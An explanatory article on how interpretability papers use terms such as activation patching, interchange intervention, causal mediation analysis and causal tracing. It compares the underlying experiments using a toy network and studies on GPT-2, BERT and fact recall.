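# Names for intervention methods in interpretability research: which terms mean the same operation and which do not

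## What happens when a researcher replaces an activation inside a network?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out which internal parts of a trained neural network produce a given behaviour, and how. Much of its evidence comes from one kind of experiment, in which a researcher runs a network, overwrites some of the numbers that one part of it has computed, lets the rest of the computation continue, and looks at how the output changes. A large change suggests that the overwritten numbers mattered for that output.

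The experiment has several names. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a guide for practitioners, begins by presenting five terms as names for a single technique: activation patching, interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) give shorter lists of the same kind.

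Other papers use some of these names for different experiments. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used "causal tracing" for obscuring the subject of a sentence with random noise and then restoring single activations to see which ones brought back the right answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, keep the name for that noise-based procedure. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, classify causal tracing as activation patching, but contrast it with resample ablation, which they describe as patching in the opposite direction. Even Heimersheim and Nanda note that "causal tracing" has a narrow and a wide use, and they advise against the term. Readers therefore have to look at the experiment itself to learn what a researcher overwrote, and with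 what.

### The parts of a transformer

These networks are mostly transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *PatchLens*, which presents a browser tool for running these experiments without code, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) mention that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A forward pass is one complete run from input text to output. An activation is the vector that some part of the network computes during a forward pass on a particular input. Unlike the network's weights, activations change from prompt to prompt.

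At every token position the model keeps a running total, the residual stream. Each layer takes in the current total and adds something to it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, give the update as an equation, which in words is

stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output.

The attention output is itself a sum over several attention heads, which move information between positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the output of a head at position i as Σ w<sub>ij</sub> x<sub>j</sub> W, where j runs over position i and all earlier positions. Here x<sub>j</sub> is the residual stream at position j, W is a matrix that the model learned in training, and the weights w<sub>ij</sub>, which the head computes afresh for each input, add up to one. The sum excludes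 later positions, so a change at one token can affect only that token and the ones after it.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, often called the feed-forward block, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The entries just after the nonlinear function are the neurons. In some models, the MLP block receives the stream with the same layer's attention output already added, while in others the two blocks run in parallel. A change to an attention head can reach the MLP block of its own layer only in the first kind of model.

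*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) calls the residual stream a natural place to intervene, since it is the main channel through which layers pass information. Overwriting the stream at some layer and position discards everything that earlier layers added at that position, whereas overwriting the output of one head leaves every other term in the stream's running total unchanged.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by one more matrix, the unembedding, to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits are meaningful only relative to each other. Researchers therefore often report a logit difference, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome".

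### The experiment, step by step

The simplest version needs two prompts that differ in one respect. Lincroft and colleagues use "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model continues with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it continues with "Rome". A researcher might want to know where the model holds the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

1. She runs the model on the source prompt, here the Eiffel Tower, and stores the activation at one chosen place. This forward pass is the source run.
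2. She runs the model on the Colosseum prompt without interfering, to have an output for comparison.
3. She runs the Colosseum prompt again, and when the computation reaches the chosen place she overwrites the activation there with the stored one. This forward pass is the base run. Everything downstream of the overwritten activation then computes as usual from the altered value.
4. She reads the output of the base run and compares it with the output from step 2.

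In one demonstration, Lincroft and colleagues stored the residual stream activation at layer 20 on the token "Tower". When they put it into the Colosseum prompt at the same layer, the model predicted "Paris". But according to Heimersheim and Nanda, the output of a patched run typically lies between the outputs that the two prompts give on their own.

A single replacement gives little evidence about where else the information might be, so researchers usually repeat the procedure over many layers, positions and components. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), which applies the method to models that control robots, notes that each measurement requires a separate full forward pass, so a fine-grained sweep of a large model takes a lot of compute.

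The source prompt determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with prompts about the Colosseum. An activation from "Il Colosseo è dentro" helps locate where the model represents the language of the prompt. One from "The Louvre is in" helps locate where it represents the landmark and recalls its city. If both prompts name the Colosseum but one asks for its city and the other for its country, the swap gives evidence about which attribute the model looks up. Swapping information that the two prompts share changes nothing, because it is present in both runs. An activation could therefore be essential for producing English and still show no effect in the Louvre experiment.

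A large effect is evidence that the relevant difference between the runs passes through the place where the activation was replaced, but it doesn't establish that the component there computed that difference. The stored activation depends on everything upstream of it in the source run, so a researcher who copies it from layer 20 also copies what the first nineteen layers contributed to it.

Papers use different names for the two runs. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses "base" and "source" for the inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda call the base the "destination", and Lincroft and colleagues call it the "target". Ferrando and colleagues also use "source" and "target", but they call the corrupted input the "source" even when they describe an experiment that overwrites that input's activations. A reader who takes "source" to mean the input that supplied the activation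 will reverse the roles of the two inputs in that experiment.

### What do(a = a′) means

Many papers write the operation with the do-operator, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal inference. The expression

Y(x | do(a = a′))

stands for the output Y on the input x when the researcher forces the activation a to take the value a′. In the experiment above, x is the Colosseum prompt and a′ is the value that a had on the Eiffel Tower prompt.

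McGrath and colleagues describe this forcing as replacing the function that normally computes a from upstream values with a constant function that always returns a′. In a diagram of the network, with an arrow from each quantity to the quantities that depend on it, this removes the arrows into a but keeps the arrows out of it. Removing the incoming arrows distinguishes intervening from merely observing. If a researcher collected prompts on which a happened to be close to a′, she could not attribute the change in output to a, because those prompts would differ in many other ways as well. With do(a = a′), the input stays the same, so any change in the output is caused by the change in a.

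The notation doesn't specify where a′ comes from. It can be the activation from another prompt or a vector of zeros. With zeros, there is no source run, so step 1 is unnecessary. Some papers don't count this as activation patching, but *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying reward models (networks that score a chatbot's replies), includes zeros in its definition.

### Seven choices that fix an experiment

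A formula this general needs a specification to go with it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) provide one for experiments on circuits in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. A circuit is a subgraph of the network that researchers propose carries out a particular task, and its faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour on that task. Miller and colleagues describe the method for testing faithfulness by six choices and treat the metric as a seventh. Two of the seven depend on the distinction between a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour under study, and a corrupted prompt, an altered version that does not.

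1. Granularity is how finely the researcher divides the network, for instance into layers, attention heads and MLP blocks, or single neurons.
2. Component type is whether the replacement reaches everything downstream (a node), one particular recipient (an edge), or one complete route from input to output (a branch).
3. The replacement value is what goes in: zeros, an average over many prompts, a value computed from a noised input, or the activation from another prompt.
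4. Token positions are the places in the prompt where the replacement happens, either all of them or a chosen few.
5. Direction is whether the researcher damages a run on the clean prompt or repairs a run on the corrupted one.
6. The set is whether she replaces activations inside the circuit or in its complement, meaning everything outside the circuit.
7. The metric is the number she computes from the output, such as a logit difference, a probability or the share of correct answers.

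Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting coarse, with the residual stream, and moving to smaller components once the rough location is known. Token positions are hard to match when the two prompts have different lengths, because position 7 in one may have no counterpart in the other. The library in *reward-lens* cuts the source activations to the length of the base sequence and copies over the positions that both have. This is simple, but the same position may hold different words in the two prompts.

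The same score can support a proposed circuit in one experiment and count against it in another, depending on the direction of the patch and which set of activations the researcher replaces. If she corrupts the circuit's activations during a clean run, the model should fail at the task. If she corrupts everything except the circuit, the model should still succeed. In a corrupted run, putting clean activations into the circuit should restore the behaviour, while putting them everywhere else should not.

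Two well-known studies show how much the settings can differ. Kevin Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model, for completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Arthur Conmy and colleagues built ACDC, an algorithm that searches for circuits by removing connections one after another. Miller and colleagues describe the two methods as follows.

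| Choice | Wang and colleagues, testing their circuit | Conmy and colleagues, ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Attention heads | Attention heads and MLP blocks |
| Component type | Nodes | Edges |
| Replacement value | Mean over prompts with other names | Activation from a corrupted prompt |
| Token positions | Specific positions | All positions |
| Direction | Damage a clean run | Damage a clean run |
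| Set | Complement of the circuit | Complement of the circuit |
| Metric | Share of the full model's logit difference that survives | KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions lie apart |

The two agree only on direction and set. Miller and colleagues compare seven earlier works on six choices, and no two works match on all six. In their own tests, faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to such choices.

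### A toy network

A very small example makes it possible to work out by hand what each choice does. Take a network whose output is

Y = B × M².

M is the component under study, and B is everything else in the network that the input affects. The letters follow Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who separate a component M from its bypass. In a transformer, the residual stream always carries information around any single component, as do the other heads in the same layer. M and B both depend on the prompt but not on each other. For simplicity, each is a single number here, though a real activation would be a vector.

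| Prompt | M | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Corrupted | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Y is also the metric, so switching from the clean to the corrupted prompt lowers the metric by 17 points. In the notation above, intervening on M gives Y(x | do(M = m)) = B(x) × m². The prompt x still determines B, while the researcher sets M.

The formula is deliberately nonlinear. Because M is squared, a given change in M has a larger effect when M is already large, and because of the multiplication, the effect of M depends on values elsewhere in the network. If the output were B + M, neither would be true, and several methods that differ in practice would return the same number.

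## Are interchange intervention, causal mediation analysis and activation patching the same operation?

In April 2020, two research groups each posted a paper in which they replaced activations in a language model with values from a second input. One group, from Harvard, the Technion, Tel Aviv University and Salesforce, called its method causal mediation analysis. The other, from Stanford and the Allen Institute for AI, called the replacement an interchange intervention. Both groups ran the four-step experiment described above, but they chose the two inputs differently and compared the output with different things.

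### Neurons and attention heads as mediators

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues studied which parts of the language model GPT-2 carry gender stereotypes about professions. They took their method from Judea Pearl and explained it with his example of a drug trial. A drug acts on a disease but also gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The aspirin is a mediator, an intermediate variable through which part of the drug's effect passes. That part is the indirect effect, and the rest is the direct effect. In the network, the input corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or attention head corresponds to the aspirin.

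Interventions are easier to study in a network than in a patient, because a researcher can run the same sentence through a model under any intervention, while nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

The running example is the prompt "The nurse said that". Vig and colleagues score it by the ratio

y = probability of "he" / probability of "she".

GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, so the ratio y is about 0.14. A model with no preference would have a ratio of 1. Changing "nurse" to "man" changes the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, which raises y to about 13.1.

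Now let z be the mediator under study, with z<sub>nurse</sub> and z<sub>man</sub> as its values on the two prompts. In the do-notation from above, the three effects are

total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1

direct effect = y(man | do(z = z<sub>nurse</sub>)) / y(nurse) − 1

indirect effect = y(nurse | do(z = z<sub>man</sub>)) / y(nurse) − 1.

For the total effect, the researcher changes the word and lets everything else change in response. In the example this gives 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. For the direct effect, she changes the word but holds the mediator at its original value. For the indirect effect, she keeps the original word but sets the mediator to the value it would have if the word were changed. If setting a neuron this way doubled the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, its indirect effect would be 1. Vig and colleagues divide by y(nurse) because the ratio varies widely between prompts,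 and they average each effect over all their prompts.

The neuron experiments used 2,873 prompts, built from 17 sentence templates and 169 professions, and replaced values only at the position of the profession word. The attention experiments used longer prompts, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The second prompt had "he" in place of "she", and the score compared the continuations "was screaming" and "was caring". These experiments replaced each head's attention weights, the w<sub>ij</sub> in the formula given earlier, and recomputed the head's output from them. The head therefore still reads the base prompt's residual stream, but mixes its vectors in the source prompt's proportions. Swapping the head's whole output would also bring over content from the source prompt, so "patching a head" can mean either experiment.

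The indirect effects were concentrated in a few places. In GPT-2 small, replacing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as replacing all of them, and the first six heads the search selected were in layers 4 and 5.

### A location for one variable of an algorithm

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, started from a guess about how BERT, an earlier transformer, might decide whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis). In their dataset, MoNLI, the two sentences differ in one word, and one of the two words names a kind of the other, as flowers are a kind of plant. "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers". Without "not", the sentence about flowers entails the one about plants instead. Each example is labeled "entailment"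 or "neutral", and 1,202 of the 2,678 examples contain "not".

A short algorithm, which the authors call INFER, labels every example correctly:

1. Compare the two words and store their relation in a variable, *lexrel*. The relation is forward if the premise has the more specific word and reverse if it has the more general one.
2. If the sentences contain "not", flip the relation.
3. Return the result, where forward means "entailment" and reverse means "neutral".

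BERT at first labelled only 2.2% of the negated examples correctly. After further training on some of them, it reached 90% on examples containing words that were not in that training data. This shows that BERT can do the task, but not which method it uses. Geiger and colleagues also trained small classifiers (probes) to predict *lexrel* from BERT's activations, and these succeeded at 34 of the 36 locations they tried. But activations can contain information that the model doesn't use, so the researchers turned to interventions.

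The 36 places come from three tokens in each of BERT's 12 layers: the word that differs in the premise, its counterpart in the hypothesis, and a special token at the start of the input. The special token can hold information about the whole input because tokens in BERT, unlike those in GPT-2, can attend to later tokens.

In an interchange intervention, the researchers run BERT on an example i, but replace the vector at a chosen location L with the one BERT computed there on another example j. They then record the output label. If BERT stores *lexrel* at L and uses it from there, the label should match what INFER would return for i with *lexrel* set to its value from j.

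In the paper's illustration, the base example contains "not" and goes from "trees" to "elms". The relation between these words is reverse, but the negation flips it to forward, so the label is "entailment". The source example goes from "pugs" to "dogs", a forward relation. After the source vector replaces the base vector in BERT, the negation should flip forward to reverse, and the label should become "neutral".

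Suppose the source example has no negation, so its label is also "entailment". BERT then outputs "entailment" for both inputs when it processes them normally, but the swap should produce "neutral". If location L held BERT's final answer instead of *lexrel*, the swap would leave the label unchanged, because it would replace one "entailment" with another.

Running one swap for every ordered pair of examples takes roughly 7 million forward passes at a single location. The authors estimated that covering all 36 locations would take almost 300 million, so they ran a random sample of swaps at every location and the full set only at the one where the sample gave the best results. This location was the third layer, at the differing word in the hypothesis.

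They then looked for groups of examples within which every swap gave the label that INFER predicts. They drew a graph with a node for each example and connected two examples whenever the swaps between them gave the predicted label. Each such group is then a clique, a set of nodes that are all connected to each other. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the largest clique in a big graph, so they used a greedy search that kept discarding the worst-connected examples. It found separate groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples.

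Together these contain 245 examples, about 9% of the dataset, which fits the word "partially" in the paper's title. Geiger and colleagues calculate that if each connection were a coin toss, the expected number of groups larger than 20 would be below 10<sup>−8</sup>. Chance of that kind is therefore a poor explanation, but it is also a baseline that is easy to beat. The largest group uses only 13 of the 69 more specific words in the dataset, so many of its members share a word, which may partly explain why their vectors are interchangeable. Geiger and colleagues instead take this concentration as a sign that the group is semantically coherent. They add that larger groups may exist, because the search was greedy and BERT might store *lexrel* in different places for different inputs.

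### The same forward pass

With the notation removed, the two procedures line up step by step.

| Step | Vig and colleagues, indirect effect | Geiger and colleagues, interchange intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Source run | "The man said that" | Example j |
| Stored value | The mediator's value, z<sub>man</sub> | The vector at location L |
| Base run | "The nurse said that" | Example i |
| Replacement | z<sub>man</sub> in place of z<sub>nurse</sub> | The vector from j in place of the vector from i |
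| Afterwards | Everything downstream computes as usual | Everything downstream computes as usual |

We can compute this for the toy network Y = B × M², using the clean prompt as the source and the corrupted prompt as the base.

1. On the clean prompt, M is 3. The researcher stores it.
2. On the corrupted prompt, M and B are both 1, and the output is 1.
3. She runs the corrupted prompt again and writes 3 in place of M. B depends only on the prompt, so it stays at 1.
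4. The output is 1 × 3² = 9.

A mediation analyst would describe this as keeping the input fixed and setting the mediator to the value it takes under the other input. Someone following Geiger and colleagues would describe it as interchanging M between two inputs. Both descriptions refer to the same computation, Y(corrupted | do(M = 3)) in the notation of the first section, and the same code would implement both. Activation patching, in the sense of writing in a value from another input, is a third name for it.

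Atticus Geiger is also the first author of *Causal Abstraction*, the theoretical paper that calls the two inputs "base" and "source". *Causal Abstraction* defines the indirect effect using an interchange intervention, as the output on x with the mediator fixed at its value on x′, minus the output on x without the intervention. Its table of interpretability methods lists the 2020 paper by Vig and colleagues under both interchange interventions and causal mediation analysis.

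The general definition of an interchange intervention is slightly broader than the run used to compute an indirect effect. Geiger and colleagues allow several source inputs at once, so different components can take their values from different inputs. The three formulas for the nurse example use only one alternative input.

The two groups also chose their inputs differently. Vig and colleagues compare prompts that differ in a single word, so a swap can transfer only information that depends on that word. In the BERT study, the two inputs can be any examples in the dataset. Their sentences may have little in common, so the vector from example j may carry much more information than *lexrel*. INFER does not use that extra information, so if BERT follows INFER at this location, none of it should affect the label.

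### An effect size or a match with an algorithm

Vig and colleagues would report the toy result as a quantity. The indirect effect of M is 9/1 − 1 = 8 and the total effect is 18/1 − 1 = 17, so changing M alone has a little under half the effect of changing the whole prompt. The researcher can compute this without a theory of what M represents. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), counts that as an advantage of scoring a model's components one by one by their indirect effects.

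To score the run as Geiger and colleagues did, a researcher needs an algorithm to compare the network with and an output that is either right or wrong. Suppose she hypothesizes that M stores one bit, which records whether M's value comes from the clean or the corrupted prompt, and that the output is "high" for clean and "low" for corrupted. Since Y is a number, she also has to set a threshold above which it counts as "high". The table shows all four combinations of base and source for two possible thresholds.

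| Base prompt | Source of M | Y | Algorithm's label | Label with threshold 5 | Label with threshold 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 18 | High | High | High |
| Clean | Corrupted | 2 | Low | Low | Low |
| Corrupted | Clean | 9 | High | High | Low |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | 1 | Low | Low | Low |

The network and the algorithm agree in all four cases with a threshold of 5, but in three with a threshold of 10, because the run that gives 9 then counts as "low". That run's indirect effect is 8 with either threshold.

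*Causal Abstraction* defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm produce the same output. It credits the measure to a 2022 paper by Geiger and others, published two years after the BERT study. If base and source are always the same input, no swap changes anything, and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy.

The same paper includes a small network built by hand to agree perfectly with an algorithm. The network takes two pairs of shapes and computes whether both pairs match or both fail to match. The algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. Code that accompanies the paper confirms that the network and algorithm agree on every interchange across the 81 possible inputs, including interchanges that draw on two sources at once.

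Accuracy is harder to interpret when the algorithm predicts that many swaps will leave the output unchanged. If nothing downstream used a particular component of the toy network, swapping that component would leave Y at 18 on the clean prompt and at 1 on the corrupted one, whatever the source. The network and the algorithm would still agree in two of the four cases, giving an accuracy of 50% even though the indirect effect is zero. MoNLI has the same problem because it was built with equal numbers of forward and reverse relations. INFER predicts that the label stays the same for about half of all pairs, and swaps at a location that BERT never used would match those predictions. Geiger and colleagues guarded against this by accepting only groups in which some of the swaps had changed BERT's label.

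A large indirect effect shows that a component matters for the output on these inputs, but not what the component represents. It could hold the word's gender, the model's final answer or something else that differs between the prompts. The "pugs" and "dogs" swap could distinguish *lexrel* from the final answer because the two hypotheses predict different labels. A researcher could also compute an effect size from that swap, such as the change in the probability of "neutral", but would still need INFER to know that an increase was the expected result.

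### What else mediation analysis includes

An indirect effect requires a swap, but a mediation analysis contains more than indirect effects. The total effect takes two ordinary runs and no intervention inside the network at all. The direct effect takes a swap with the inputs exchanged, since the researcher runs "The man said that" and holds the mediator at its value from the nurse prompt. In the toy network, she would run the clean prompt with M held at 1, which gives 2 × 1² = 2 and a direct effect of 2/1 − 1 = 1. (Papers follow two conventions about which of these runs defines the "natural indirect effect".)

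In the toy example, the direct and indirect effects add up to 1 + 8 = 9, but the total effect is 17. The missing 8 comes from the multiplication. Raising B from 1 to 2 adds 1 to the output when M is 1, but 9 when M is 3. If a network only added its parts together, the direct and indirect effects would sum to the total. Vig and colleagues found that the sum came close to the total for attention heads in GPT-2, which surprised them because the model is so nonlinear.

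In the same study, the indirect effects of individual neurons in GPT-2 small summed to 4.0, but replacing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Measuring neurons only one at a time would therefore have missed nearly all of the combined effect.

Mediation analysis also allows replacement values that don't come from another input. Mueller and colleagues define the indirect effect as

m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)),

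where m is the metric, z₁ is the mediator's natural value on input x, and z₂ is some alternative. The alternative may be the value from an input with a different answer, but it may also be an average over many inputs, or zero. By this definition a researcher can measure an indirect effect by ablation, without any source run. *Causal Abstraction* likewise treats mediation analysis as compatible with both ablations and interchange interventions.

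The order of subtraction also differs. Vig and colleagues subtract the undisturbed output from the patched one, while Mueller and colleagues do the opposite. The toy run that scored 8 would score 1 − 9 = −8 under their definition. Readers comparing indirect effects across papers have to check the sign convention before concluding that a component promotes a behaviour in one study and suppresses it in another.

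Some researchers use the term more broadly. In the journal version of their survey, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) propose mediation analysis as a perspective on interpretability research in general. They sort the field's work by the kind of mediator that researchers study and how they search for it. The 2024 version already includes whole layers, neurons, attention heads and directions in activation space among the mediators. So when researchers describe their method as causal mediation analysis, readers can tell that they treat the network's components as mediators, but still have to check which value they wrote into those components.

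### Mediation as a chain of three variables

*Causal Abstraction* formally states how mediation and interchange interventions are related. Its theory describes when a simple causal model accurately summarizes a more detailed one. To include mediation, Geiger and colleagues reduce a network to three variables: the input X, a chosen set of hidden activations Z, and the output Y. They leave all other variables out of the diagram, but the arrows between these three still include the influence of the omitted variables.

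If the whole effect of the input passes through Z, the diagram is a chain, X → Z → Y. If some of the effect bypasses Z, the diagram also has a direct arrow from X to Y. The paper states that the direct arrow is absent exactly when the indirect effect through Z equals the total effect, and it calls such a Z a complete mediator. In the toy network, the indirect effect of M is 8 and the total effect is 17, so the diagram keeps the direct arrow, which represents B.

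Large sets of activations can be complete mediators for uninteresting reasons. Vig and colleagues used prompts that differed only in the profession word. Replacing every neuron's activation at that word at once was equivalent to replacing the word itself, so the indirect effect equalled the total effect by definition. Complete mediation is more informative when Z is a small part of the network.

On this account, mediation analysis is a special case of causal abstraction in which the simple model is a chain and specifies only that the effect passes through Z. INFER is a stronger hypothesis because it also specifies what the activations represent and how the output depends on them. INFER is also not a chain, because its result depends on both *lexrel* and whether the sentences contain "not", and information about "not" reaches the result without going through *lexrel*. So even in a network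 that followed INFER exactly, the activations that stored *lexrel* would not be a complete mediator. The total effect can also be very different from the effect of swapping *lexrel* alone. In the "pugs" and "dogs" example, when the source example has no negation, changing the whole input leaves the label at "entailment", so the total effect on the label is zero, but swapping only *lexrel* changes the label to "neutral".

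### When "activation patching" became the common name

Researchers were altering activations before any of these names were in common use. Mueller and colleagues mention that Giulianelli and others used a probe to adjust a language model's activations in 2018, and that David Bau and others forced neurons on or off in image-generating networks in 2019. Mueller and colleagues date the wider popularity of such experiments to the 2020 paper by Vig and colleagues.

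The term "activation patching" was well established by 2023 and 2024. Zhang and Nanda used it in the title of their 2023 paper on best practices, and Heimersheim and Nanda made it the lead term of their 2024 guide. It is less clear who used it first. The earliest use that Geiger and colleagues discuss in *Causal Abstraction* is in Kevin Wang and colleagues' study of the circuit that completes sentences about John and Mary. They cite the study as a 2023 publication and don't present it as the origin of the term.

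The meaning of "activation patching" had already begun to broaden by then. According to Geiger and colleagues, Wang's group used the term for interchange interventions, including nested ones, in which the replacement value comes from a run that itself had a value replaced. Conmy's group, Zhang and Nanda, and Heimersheim and Nanda also counted ablations as activation patching. In 2024, Ghandeharioun and others extended the term to arbitrary transformations of an activation. *Causal Abstraction* proposes its own distinctions between the terms, but says that an "activation patch" is usually an interchange intervention on a neural network.

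## What does causal tracing do that other activation patching does not?

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022 as an application of causal mediation analysis and cited the work of Vig and colleagues as the example they followed. The two procedures differ mainly in how the researchers made the second input. Vig and colleagues changed a word in the prompt, whereas Meng and colleagues kept the same prompt and added random noise to the vectors that represent its subject. Other researchers have since used "causal tracing" for experiments without noise, for experiments that run in the opposite direction, and for activation patching in general.

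### Three runs on one prompt

Meng and colleagues wanted to know where GPT models store facts. Their main experiments used GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right answer is "Seattle". Causal tracing uses three kinds of run.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The researchers store its state, meaning the residual stream, at every token after every layer.
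2. In the corrupted run, they add noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. An embedding is the vector that stands for a token before the first layer. The noise comes from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. The model then continues as usual and will probably give a wrong answer.
3. In the restoration run, the noise stays in the embeddings, but at one token and one layer the researchers overwrite the state with the one they stored from the clean run. Everything downstream computes from there without further interference.

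The clean run is therefore the source run, and the noised run is the base run. The metric is the probability of the correct answer:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted).

These are differences, whereas Vig and colleagues used ratios. Meng and colleagues also tried the direct effect but found it noisy and uninformative.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" restores the hidden state at each layer and token in turn and plots the indirect effects as a heat map. A ten-token prompt has 480 such states in GPT-2 XL. The paper also samples the noise ten times for each prompt, so a full map would take 4,800 restorations.

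The network's structure determines some entries of the causal tracing map in advance. Noise added to the subject doesn't affect earlier tokens, so restoring their states changes nothing. Restoring the last layer's state at the last token fully recovers the clean prediction, because the model computes the prediction from that state alone.

### What the maps showed

Meng and colleagues averaged their results over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The mean probability of the correct answer was 27.0% in clean runs and about 8.5% in corrupted runs, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

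Two regions of the map stood out. One was in the last layers at the last token, where the model is about to answer, and the researchers had expected that. The other was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. There the average indirect effect peaked at 8.7 points, at layer 15. (The paper's appendix says that restoring the state at this point raised the probability to 15.0% on average, which would make the effect about 6.5 points, so the two figures don't quite agree.)

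The researchers then restored the outputs of MLP and attention blocks separately. Restoring a single block had a negligible effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time, from four below the chosen layer to five above it. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP blocks and 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

The 6.6 points are therefore the joint effect of ten MLP blocks. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring such a window of layers with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, windows of three, five and ten layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sums. Zhang and Nanda suggest this may be because a window keeps corrupted information from flowing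 between the restored layers, or because several layers together perform a computation that none of them can do alone. They recommend trying single layers first.

Meng and colleagues found further evidence that the MLP blocks matter by restoring a state at the subject token while holding the MLP outputs at that token to their values from the corrupted run. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while the effect of states in higher layers depended little on the MLP blocks. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead did not produce this difference between layers. The states in the lowest layers seem to matter because later MLP blocks process them.

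From these results, Meng and colleagues hypothesised that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject while the model processes the subject's last token. Some prompts did not fit this pattern; for "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows". The paper then introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a fact by altering the weights of one MLP block. Researchers often call the whole paper ROME, and "ROME-style" tracing means the tracing procedure with noise.

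### Why use noise?

Adding noise requires only one prompt, so a researcher doesn't have to find a second subject with the same number of tokens or match positions between two sentences. Zhang and Nanda generally recommend swapping in a similar word, but they accept noise when the tokens don't line up or no similar word exists.

Causal tracing depends on adding enough noise. When Meng and colleagues reduced the noise's standard deviation to that of the embeddings, the average total effect became very small, which left little for a restoration to recover. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with only slightly less noise than the original study used, the model can still find the correct answer. The distribution of the noise mattered less. Meng and colleagues found that uniform noise and Gaussian noise matched to the mean and covariance of the embeddings both produced total effects large enough for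 tracing. Adding noise to the token after the subject as well gave substantially the same results.

Computing a logit difference requires a specific wrong answer to compare with the correct one. Replacing the subject with the Colosseum provides one, "Rome", but adding noise to the subject does not. To compute logit differences for noised prompts, Zhang and Nanda used the wrong answer from the matching replacement prompt.

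Noise can also remove information that a swap preserves. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both landmarks, so the prompt still names a landmark after a swap between them. Strong noise can hide both which landmark the prompt names and the fact that it names one. A component that carries only the information that the prompt names a landmark could then show an effect under noise but not under the swap. Zhang and Nanda found that the two methods can identify different components.

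### Where the noise goes

The noise enters at the input, but the value written into the component under study is clean. In the toy network, Y = B × M², the clean prompt gives M = 3, B = 2 and Y = 18. Suppose that one draw of noise on this prompt's input gives M = 0 and B = 0.5, so that Y = 0. Restoring M to 3 while the noise stays in the input gives

Y = 0.5 × 3² = 4.5.

With the corrupted prompt as the base run, the same replacement gave 1 × 3² = 9. The researcher writes the same value into M both times, so the whole difference comes from B, which she never touches. The indirect effect of M is 4.5 out of a total effect of 18 with noise, and 8 out of 17 with the corrupted prompt. In other words, M appears to carry a quarter of the effect in one experiment and almost half in the other. (The ratio that Vig and colleagues used would be undefined for the noised run, because it would divide by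 zero.)

The table adds two experiments that use the clean prompt as the base run.

| Base run | Value written into M | B | Y before | Y after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt with noise on the input | 3, from the clean run | 0.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Corrupted prompt | 3, from the clean run | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Clean prompt | 0, from the noised run | 2 | 18 | 0 |
| Clean prompt | 1, from the corrupted prompt | 2 | 18 | 2 |

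The first row is causal tracing as Meng and colleagues performed it. The method combines two interventions, one that adds noise and one that restores a clean value. The configuration code for the replication in *pyvene* (2024), a software library for intervening on neural networks, lists them separately, as one noise intervention at the input and one ordinary replacement for each restored layer.

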